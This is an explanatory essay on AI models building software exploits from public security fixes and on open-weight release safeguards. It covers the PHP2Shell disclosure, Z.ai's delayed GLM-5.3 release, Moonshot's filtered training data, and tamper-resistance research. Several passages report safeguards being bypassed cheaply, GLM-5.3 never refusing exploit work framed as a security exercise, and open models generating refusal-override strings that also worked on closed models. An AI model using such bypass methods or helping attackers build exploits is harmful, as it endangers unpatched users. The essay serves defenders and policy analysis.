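Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the update that fixed the flaw. It built all eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Microsoft's service for managing updates typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a customer's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

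Microsoft had judged that attackers were unlikely or less likely to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and took full control with one that Microsoft had put in its "unlikely" category. An organisation that delays the patches with the lowest ratings may leave open flaws that an attacker can already exploit.

A real attack would be harder than the Firefox test. Xiao and colleagues ran the JavaScript engine by itself, so the model did not have to get past the rest of the browser's protections. They also gave the model the relevant change, whereas an attacker watching Firefox's public code would have to pick it out from many ordinary ones. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. The reported times are also the best of three attempts.

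Access to Mythos Preview was restricted at the time, so few attackers could have used it. The results for Opus 4.8 matter more for the period before the window closes, because that model was on general sale. It built two Firefox exploits, although customers would have had to get past its safeguards to use it that way.

### GLM-5.3 on six Firefox releases

Four months later, Epoch AI tried a similar experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out.

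GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attempt. For all six versions it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Unlike Anthropic's test, this one required a complete attack on the browser.

Each successful attack cost about 1,000 dollars in computing, but Epoch AI had spent more than 100,000 dollars before that on experiments and on building a realistic offline environment. An attacker could spread such a fixed cost over many releases. If preparation costs $F$ and each attack costs $c$, the average cost over $n$ releases is

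$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

If $F$ is 100,000 dollars and $c$ is 1,000, the cost per release is about 17,700 dollars over six releases and 2,900 over a year of weekly ones. The preparation would deter many petty criminals but not a well-funded group. Anyone who posted a finished setup online would save others most of the cost.

The six successes are not fully independent. For the most recent versions, every attack combined a flaw revealed by a fix with a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. Later attacks of this kind should be harder, because the attacker will have to find a replacement for it. But GLM-5.3 found such a flaw once, so defenders can't assume that it would fail to find another.

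GLM-5.3 never refused, and none of the companies hosting it intervened. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and an attacker could just as easily describe it that way.

Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and all of them failed. Ament and colleagues don't think this is strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. But an attacker with the same model and budget would have broken into only one of the two major browsers, so the design of the software matters as well as the speed of its updates.

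Human attackers, with or without AI, can be just as fast. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream said his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (July 2026).

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language used on the servers of roughly 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The case shows how long a repair can take when everyone involved treats it as urgent, and how hard it is to keep the repair secret.

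| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports that it can run code through the flaw; OpenAI reports the same underlying cause |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
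| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers leak, and PHP brings its release forward |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixes |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell |

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the first signs of the problem appeared during repairs that followed an outside audit. Nobody knew then how to exploit it. PHP's security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers new ways to overload a server, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called this a structural failure.

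Calif's audit was part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects. OpenAI says that Calif found a critical flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and that Wiz discovered both flaws independently. Krazit (2026) notes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the programme gives projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Controlled access to AI helped the defenders here. A person had already noticed the underlying problem in 2024, so the 2026 research mainly contributed a working attack, which ended the argument over whether the problem was urgent.

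The fix took 71 days, even though it was the top priority from 11 August for everyone working on security at the foundation, and they eventually worked through weekends. Calif had shown that the attack worked 12 days after starting its audit. The flaws were in PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every web request uses, so a careless fix could have broken many websites.

A repair this slow would miss Anthropic's new disclosure deadline for serious flaws. Even with the 14-day extension, 30 days would have run out 27 days before PHP had a fix. Publishing the details then would have shown attackers a flaw that no website owner could yet patch.

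#### The broken embargo

The people preparing the fix had agreed to an *embargo*, a promise to keep the flaws secret until a set date, in this case 22 October. Two days earlier, a forum user posted that two critical PHP flaws were about to become public, and gave their CVE numbers. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed the leak was real. That evening PHP announced it would release the fixes the next day, as The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) recounts. The user later said they had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

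The post did not explain how the flaws worked, so attackers mainly learned where to look. Publishing the repaired software early was potentially worse, because anyone could compare it with the old version. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, of publishing the repaired software early. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified protecting customers at once. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up.

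Some evidence supports Lorenc. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several other security companies also saw attempts before the patches came out. These attempts may have failed, and a few attempts don't settle whether one supplier should act ahead of the rest. But if Amazon's record is right, someone outside the embargo knew about the flaws, or had found them independently, three days before the leak.

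After the fixes were released, website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had worked. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline as a precaution.

By 30 October, a wave of mass hacks seemed to have largely failed to appear, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). Three weeks later, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Slashdot, 2026) called the flaws "widely exploited". Both descriptions could be accurate if most large sites updated quickly and attackers then attacked the rest. Some sites that had updated had to update again in November, when PHP repaired the incomplete fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*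 (Arghire, 2026).

### Ways to shorten the gap

#### Faster releases

Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week. Suppose attackers need two days to build an exploit, and each fix enters the public code on a random day and ships with the next release. With a release every four weeks, attackers can use the exploit for an average of 12 days before the update comes out. With weekly releases, the average falls to 1.8 days.

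Fixes that need more testing will miss the next release, and users then take time to install updates, so the real figures will be higher. Weekly releases also leave less time to catch mistakes. Organisations that test each update before installing it must test four times as often or skip some of the testing. Faster releases would have helped little with PHP, where the developers spent most of the 71 days working on the fix itself.

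#### Keeping fixes private

Developers can keep a fix out of their public code until the update is ready, which removes the first part of the patch gap. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. In an open-source project, keeping the fix private means fewer people can review it before it ships.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain when software reaches users through many companies. PHP gave its patches to Linux distributions in advance so that they could have updates ready on the day of release. Each additional company in the secret protects more users on that day but is also another possible source of a leak. If 50 organisations each have a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is

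$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

After the PHP leak, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI. Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Leaving that decision to one party could mean that fewer people learn of a flaw early, but the maintainers would still have to choose between protecting users early and keeping the flaw secret.

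Keeping a fix private until its release doesn't protect users between the release and when they install it, because the release itself reveals what changed. Closed source code is only a partial defence, as Mythos Preview showed on Windows. Epoch AI has not tested whether open models can do the same, but expects the threat to grow.

#### Automatic updates

Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart to install them, so most users get a fix without knowing about it. Servers are harder to update this way. A PHP fix usually goes from the project to a Linux distribution, then to a hosting company or administrator. Barnes (2026) interviewed an engineer who had worked on the PHP fixes about why they reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach laptops, in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

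Installing updates automatically also removes the chance to catch a faulty one first. A company may reasonably accept that risk for browsers, where a failure inconveniences one person at a time, but not for a payment system or a hospital's records.

#### Protection without a patch

Some measures make a flaw harder to exploit even if nobody has fixed it. Firefox's layers of protection, for example, meant that GLM-5.3 had to find a second flaw. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust that prevent common memory errors, and using hardware protections that block whole classes of exploit. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they don't depend on users installing each fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. However, rewriting old code is slow and expensive, and can introduce new mistakes.

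Network companies can also filter out known attacks before they reach a server. OpenAI says Cloudflare, Wiz and others helped prepare protections before the PHP flaws became public. PHP's advisory, archived under *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), included settings that would block some forms of attack, but listed an update as the only complete solution. Taking a site offline stops such attacks, but its users lose the service.

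### Systems that never get the fix

All of these measures except the filters and settings require someone to update or rebuild the software. Many systems have nobody to do that. On 20 October, about 884,000 internet-facing machines reported running PHP 8.1 or older, versions the PHP project no longer supports, according to a count by the security company Mallory that The Hacker News published. That was 59 percent of the machines that reported a version.

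Some of these machines were probably safe soon afterwards, because certain Linux distributions patch old versions themselves. PHP's security team also made an exception and published source code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. But these fixes help only if an administrator finds and installs them, which is unlikely on a website its owner has forgotten.

Even organisations with security staff leave many known flaws open. WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity* cites a report finding that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The typical organisation had 50 percent more such flaws to fix, so the decline may reflect a heavier workload rather than less effort. AI-assisted searches for flaws will add to that workload.

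Factory control systems, medical devices and household gadgets are often harder to patch. Some can go offline only during fixed maintenance periods, and others accept updates only from the manufacturer, which may have stopped issuing them.

For a machine that nobody will ever patch, the repair time $R$ is infinite. If half of all vulnerable machines are like this, defenders can protect at most half of them by patching, however long the window lasts. Delaying the release of an open model still postpones attacks on the machines that are never patched, which is worth something, but the danger to them is the same when the delay ends.

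Publishing a fix can even make these machines less safe, as Rescorla argued in 2005, because it shows attackers a flaw that they might otherwise have missed. In the PHP case, withholding the fix would probably not have protected them for long. Wiz found both flaws independently, which suggests that a capable attacker could have found them too. Calif and OpenAI also reported the same cause on the same day, but this is weaker evidence because they were working in the same programme.

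Owners can still use the patching window to find such systems and replace them, or at least disconnect them from the internet. Like the preparation Toner described, this work can begin before the restricted model exists. But owners need to know where the old machines are, and on the day of the PHP release many operators could not say whether they ran PHP.

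## Delaying the weights or removing hazardous knowledge first

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to reduce the danger by waiting, which gives defenders more time, or by making the model less useful to attackers. In the second half of 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing its weights, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, removed hacking material from its training data.

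### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. But Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

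Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, 14 days after the announcement. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the release the following morning in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), and Cornelißen (2026) gives the same release date in *GLM-5.3*.

In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai said it would spend the two weeks on security assessments and stronger safeguards, and would reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. It also announced Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to its models for defensive work. Chinese security firms and universities had been testing GLM-5.3 before the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Qi An Xin, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and Tsinghua University among the testers, and reports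 that they searched 269 software projects.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before. That makes the delay a useful precedent, but its effect on safety is harder to judge. The model card lists benchmark scores but no results from the safety review, and Z.ai had given an approximate release date before the review was finished. A review can only protect anyone if a bad result would change the plan, and Z.ai did not say what result would have made it wait longer or retrain the model.

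Z.ai's strengthened safeguards did not work well either, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques a month later. The restriction to verified users became largely ineffective on 28 August. Axios reported that Z.ai had conceded in its announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the published model.

Z.ai kept some legal control through the licence, which permits commercial use and fine-tuning. IT之家 quotes Li Zixuan of Z.ai as saying that a security review is required only for companies with more than ten billion dollars in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This covers a few giant cloud providers but not smaller hosting companies, and criminals would ignore the licence. Hardware is probably a bigger obstacle for most people. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the requirement brutal. Even so, the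 model's download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though many of these will be automated or repeated.

### Two weeks compared with repair times

Fourteen days is short compared with almost every repair time that public programmes have reported. Anthropic initially reported an average of two weeks just to patch a serious open-source flaw, PHP's developers needed 71 days, and organisations take a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw that attackers are already using.

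Z.ai also had its own backlog. By the day of the announcement, it had disclosed 53 of its 2,436 findings. To report the other 2,383 before the weights came out, it would have had to send about 170 a day, eight times the rate at which Anthropic's reports to maintainers grew between May and November. Maintainers could not have fixed them that fast.

Commey's formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If defenders needed three months on average to finish their protection and started on 14 August, they had a 14 percent chance of finishing before both the release of the weights and the point when sophisticated attackers found a substitute. This estimate uses Commey's baseline for how fast those attackers find one.

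Organisations in Project Glasswing had started in April, so the delay added to the time they already had. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, they had 143 days to patch, instead of the 129 they would have had without the delay. For the same kind of defender, the two extra weeks raise the chance of finishing in time from 67 to 69 percent.

The announcement may have helped more than the extra days, because it alerted people outside the partner programme. Three days later, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company that took the warning seriously could install overdue updates or take an old server offline within two weeks, without access to the model.

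Moonshot leaves almost as long a gap but doesn't present it as a safety measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own interface for 12 days before the weights came out. Anyone, including attackers, could use the model during that time, whereas Z.ai gave access only to its partners.

A delay would have to last months to help with most repairs. That is a lot to ask of a company that attracts customers by releasing open models, since they may have moved to a competitor's model by then. The delay also gains nothing if another developer publishes a similar model first.

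### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot published an unusually clear account of how K3.1 Pro became good at hacking. According to Maier, the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, and Moonshot traced the rise to security material mixed into the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. *Mid-training* is a stage between the first training on a huge body of text and the final post-training. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both mid-training and reinforcement learning and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

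Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test. The model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel or Node.js, the compiled program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has to get its own code to run with the program's usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for the filtered and unfiltered versions and two other open models.

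| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Further training had raised the score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and removing hazardous knowledge lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Maier praises the comparison as rare and valuable, but points out that 81 percent is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

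Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. Moonshot keeps the test private, so nobody else can repeat it. All four percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, of which 7, 19, 17 and 18 were solved, though a test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If there were only 21, the model solved just two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be due to chance.

Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts works also affects the comparison. If a model solves a share $s$ of the tasks within three attempts, all tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, its success rate on a single attempt is

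$$p = 1-(1-s)^{1/3}$$

This gives 54 percent for the unfiltered version and 43 percent for the released, filtered one. Under the same assumptions, both would solve more than 99 percent of the tasks within ten attempts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the filtered model may fail some of them however often it tries. Still, an attacker who can easily retry loses less from the filtering than one who gets a single attempt.

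#### Whether fine-tuning would bring the ability back

Moonshot compared two versions of its own model, but it did not compare the released version with one that an attacker had trained further, which is the comparison that matters once the weights are public.

There are good reasons to expect that the ability would return. The removed material is easy to find, because there are many public write-ups of old flaws and exploits. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and began filtering only at that stage, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot's unfiltered version shows how capable this base model can become when its training includes security tasks.

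An attacker would have to rent enough machines to train a model with about three trillion parameters and build a supply of practice tasks. That is probably too much for a petty criminal, though not for a state agency or a well-funded group.

### Filtering biology text before training starts

Filtering has worked better in an experiment on biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

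Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on risky areas of biology. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier sorted the remaining documents into those about the unwanted topics and those about ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than one percent of the computing used to train a model.

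They also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught. This cut 8.4 percent of the documents from the main training text, many of them presumably harmless, but did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about biological threats to test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, failed at least ten times sooner.

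This makes sense if fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses information it has already learned. Fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's training to withhold that information, but teaching it something it never learned takes more text and computing.

The attack used 300 million tokens, while the original training used 550 billion, about 1,800 times as many. An attacker with a larger budget and enough suitable text might get further. The test used multiple-choice questions on subjects that are close to weapons work but not dangerous themselves. A model that fails them probably can't help much with a weapon, but the experiment did not test that directly.

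The other limit is that a user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant facts, as a search tool might, the model could use them. Adding a second safeguard, described below, made this harder, but none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the facts.

Their models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be better at filling gaps from related knowledge. Developers also have to filter the data before the most expensive stage of training, so applying the method to an existing base model means retraining it from scratch.

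### Why software is harder to filter

Biological filtering removes facts about a fairly narrow set of subjects, and most users never need them. But a coding model needs the same understanding of how programs go wrong that an attacker wants, as KrASIA notes of GLM-5.3. Moonshot's result is consistent with this, since most of the ability to build exploits remained after the company removed the security material and kept the coding tasks.

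In software, the user also routinely gives the model the information it lacks. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint about the flaw. When GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox for Epoch AI, it worked from public fixes. If a biology model has never read about a pathogen, someone has to find the literature for it, but an attacker with a software target usually has the program already.

Removing hazardous knowledge also hinders defenders, who use working exploits to confirm that reported flaws are real. A model that can't write exploits would leave more of that work to reviewers, who are already scarce.

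There may be a partial solution, because models' abilities to find flaws and to exploit them improve at different rates. In the GLM-5.3 model card, scores for several leading models range from 77 to 85 percent on CyberGym, which mostly measures finding known flaws, and from 24 to 78 on ExploitBench. Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the CyberGym score rose by 7 points and the ExploitBench score by 30.

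Some of the difference may arise because the models are close to the maximum score on CyberGym. But the scores suggest that good coding models can all find flaws, while their skill at building exploits depends more on how the developer trained them. If so, a developer could leave out the exploit training and publish a model that is good at finding flaws but mediocre at exploiting them. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 make the same distinction and can enforce it, whereas an open model would keep it only until somebody did the missing training.

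### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer might try to make an open model resist retraining by attackers. Several groups proposed ways to do this in 2023 and 2024, the best-known being TAR (Tamirisa et al., 2024). During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model for harm, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Ideally, the attacker ends up with a model that still refuses or has become useless.

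*Circuit breaking*, also from 2024, works on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The developer trains the model so that harmful text produces activations as unrelated as possible to the original ones, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. This scrambles the model's handling of dangerous subjects and should leave its other abilities intact. Circuit breaking is the second safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues combined with filtering.

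Most of these defences did not last. A 2025 review by O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often sooner. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate to train, and because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

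Newer results are much the same. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open models, including some with built-in defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found current defences largely unsuccessful. The most damaging attack usually combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It also compared post-trained models with their base models, and which of the two resisted tampering better differed between Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that works on one model family will work on another.

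*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that fine-tuning defences leave the harmful knowledge from initial training in place, so an attacker may be able to draw it out without any fine-tuning.

A developer of an open model also has to choose its defence once, at release, while attackers can keep trying new methods for years. A model released in August may resist every technique known at the time but fail against one published in October.

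Partial resistance could still have some value. Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If a defence raised that to $100,000, far fewer people would try. The benefit would end once one of them posted the altered model, but that might take months, and each month would be as useful as a month's delay in releasing the weights.

AISI, which has surveyed the open problems in managing the risks of open models, does not expect any single method to be enough. It groups the available methods into training, safeguards, auditing and access, and thinks that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk, although none guarantees safety. The biology experiment gives some support to this, since filtering and circuit breaking compensated for each other's weaknesses, though not against an attacker who also combined methods.

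### Testing the worst case before release

Attackers will modify an open model, so a developer learns little by testing only the version it plans to publish. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, which it calls *malicious fine-tuning*.

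For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training text, so a test without browsing would have missed the weakness that *Deep Ignorance* describes. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code.

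OpenAI then tested the altered model for serious risks. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level OpenAI calls "High" in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

OpenAI's two comparisons support different arguments. The comparison with o3 is about absolute danger. If even the worst version of gpt-oss is weaker than a model below the threshold, it is below the threshold too. The comparison with other open models is about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A new model adds little risk of this kind if attackers can already download an equally good one.

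Moonshot used a version of the second argument for K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But closed models are the wrong comparison for marginal risk, because an attacker using one has to get past its filters and avoid a ban. An open model removes those obstacles even if it is no more capable. Moonshot's own table supports a better argument, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro.

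By that standard, GLM-5.3 added much more. It scored 54 percent on ExploitBench. When Z.ai published it, the best of the rival open models in GLM-5.3's model card that had an ExploitBench score was Kimi K3, with 32 percent.

#### How much effort the worst case should include

A worst-case test shows only what the testers achieved with their budget and methods. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. About three months later, after much more reinforcement learning, its unfiltered successor solved nine-tenths of them. Testers who spent a modest sum fine-tuning K3 in July could honestly have reported a worst case far below what Moonshot achieved by October.

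A developer should therefore say which attacker it is testing against. Spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning may be a fair test of what a petty criminal could do. For a state, the developer would have to assume an effort close to its own next training run, which is expensive to imitate and may produce a result the developer doesn't want.

Better tools can also raise the worst case after a developer has tested a model. In AISLE's test, gpt-oss-120b worked out the OpenBSD attack from a selected piece of code. A harness that picks out suspicious code could make an old open model more useful to an attacker than it was on the day of its release. AISLE's result doesn't show that OpenAI's assessment was wrong.

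Marginal risk has a further problem when several developers rely on it in turn, because each release may add little while the total grows quickly. Kimi K3 scored only about eight points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, and the next developer could measure its own increase from Kimi K3's score. The best score for an open model more than doubled between June and August.

One remedy is to fix the comparison at a certain date, so that a series of small steps counts as a large one. A developer could also check how many of the flaws its model can find or exploit are still unpatched on users' machines. For software, this would tie the release to patching, which the delay is meant to allow time for. The check would need figures on installed patches that Z.ai and Moonshot did not have, and that even Anthropic, with its dashboard of patches, could supply only in part.

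## What openness gives researchers, defenders and the public

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 but no results from its safety review. Anthropic keeps the weights of Mythos Preview private but publishes a dashboard that counts the flaws its models find and the patches that follow. Each company publishes something the other withholds, so a general call for transparency doesn't settle what a developer should release.

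### Four things a developer can publish

A developer can publish a model's weights, the results of tests on it, the research methods behind it, and the flaws it has found in other people's software. It can publish any of these without the others.

| What the developer publishes | Example | Use to defenders and researchers | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GLM-5.3 | They can run, study and alter the model | The model's full ability, with removable safeguards |
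| Test results | Anthropic's exploit counts for Mythos Preview | They learn how urgent repairs are | A hint about which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking |
| Research methods | Moonshot's account of how K3.1 Pro became good at hacking | They learn which training to leave out | A recipe, for anyone with enough chips |
| Flaws found | The PHP fixes of October 2026 | They learn what to repair | A target, until users install the fix |

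Test results probably help attackers least, since a benchmark score can't be used to break into a system. But a developer may not want to publish bad results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, argues for open evaluations and open reporting on risk, but notes that developers of open models may currently have little incentive to provide them.

Published weights can also help people attack other models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used two open models to generate strings of characters that override a model's refusals. The method also worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

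A model's weights reveal little about how a developer made it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that weights don't disclose the training data, the working conditions of the people who labelled that data, or the harm the model does once people use it. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, its researcher James Landay thinks almost every laboratory that publishes weights tells people whether they can run the model, but not whether they can trust it or build the next one from it.

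### When publication helps defenders more

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, both sides cited practices from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated the model, objected that security researchers often delay publishing a flaw by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that lessons from software flaws carry over to AI.

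"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain if publication gets more people working on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if it is easy to distribute. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because developers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically.

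Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often similarly hard to fix. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth.

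Models that are good at hacking fall in between. They attack software, which maintainers can patch, so defenders have more use for them than for a voice generator. But patching can be slow, as the PHP fix and Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws show. Maintainers also get less immediate use from weights than from a flaw report, because someone has to run the model and find the flaw before the repair can start.

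#### Who gains most

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a publication but not to have made the discovery themselves. Suppose a share $a$ of some group could use the published material, and a share $d$ would have obtained and used it anyway. Publication then adds

$$a - d$$

For a paper on a new hacking method, $a$ might be 5 percent and $d$ 0 percent for petty criminals, compared with 70 and 10 percent for organised gangs and 100 and 90 percent for state agencies. Gangs would gain the most, with a difference of 60 points between $a$ and $d$. If the developer publishes model weights instead of a paper, users don't need to train a model, so many more petty criminals could benefit.

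Among defenders, open release most helps organisations that have skilled staff but no place in a restricted programme. Microsoft and Google have had Mythos Preview since April, so a comparable open model adds little for them. A clinic without engineers can't run a large model.

#### The argument that someone else will publish

Developers sometimes defend a release by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every developer could use it. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. Kapoor and colleagues instead take a marginal-risk approach, which compares a release with what people can already get.

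I think the marginal approach is better for predicting what one company's restraint would achieve. If DeepSeek has already published a model that is better at exploits, Moonshot gives defenders little extra time by withholding its own. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is more useful for considering a rule that would bind both companies.

### Open software and open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter on X in favour of open weights. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

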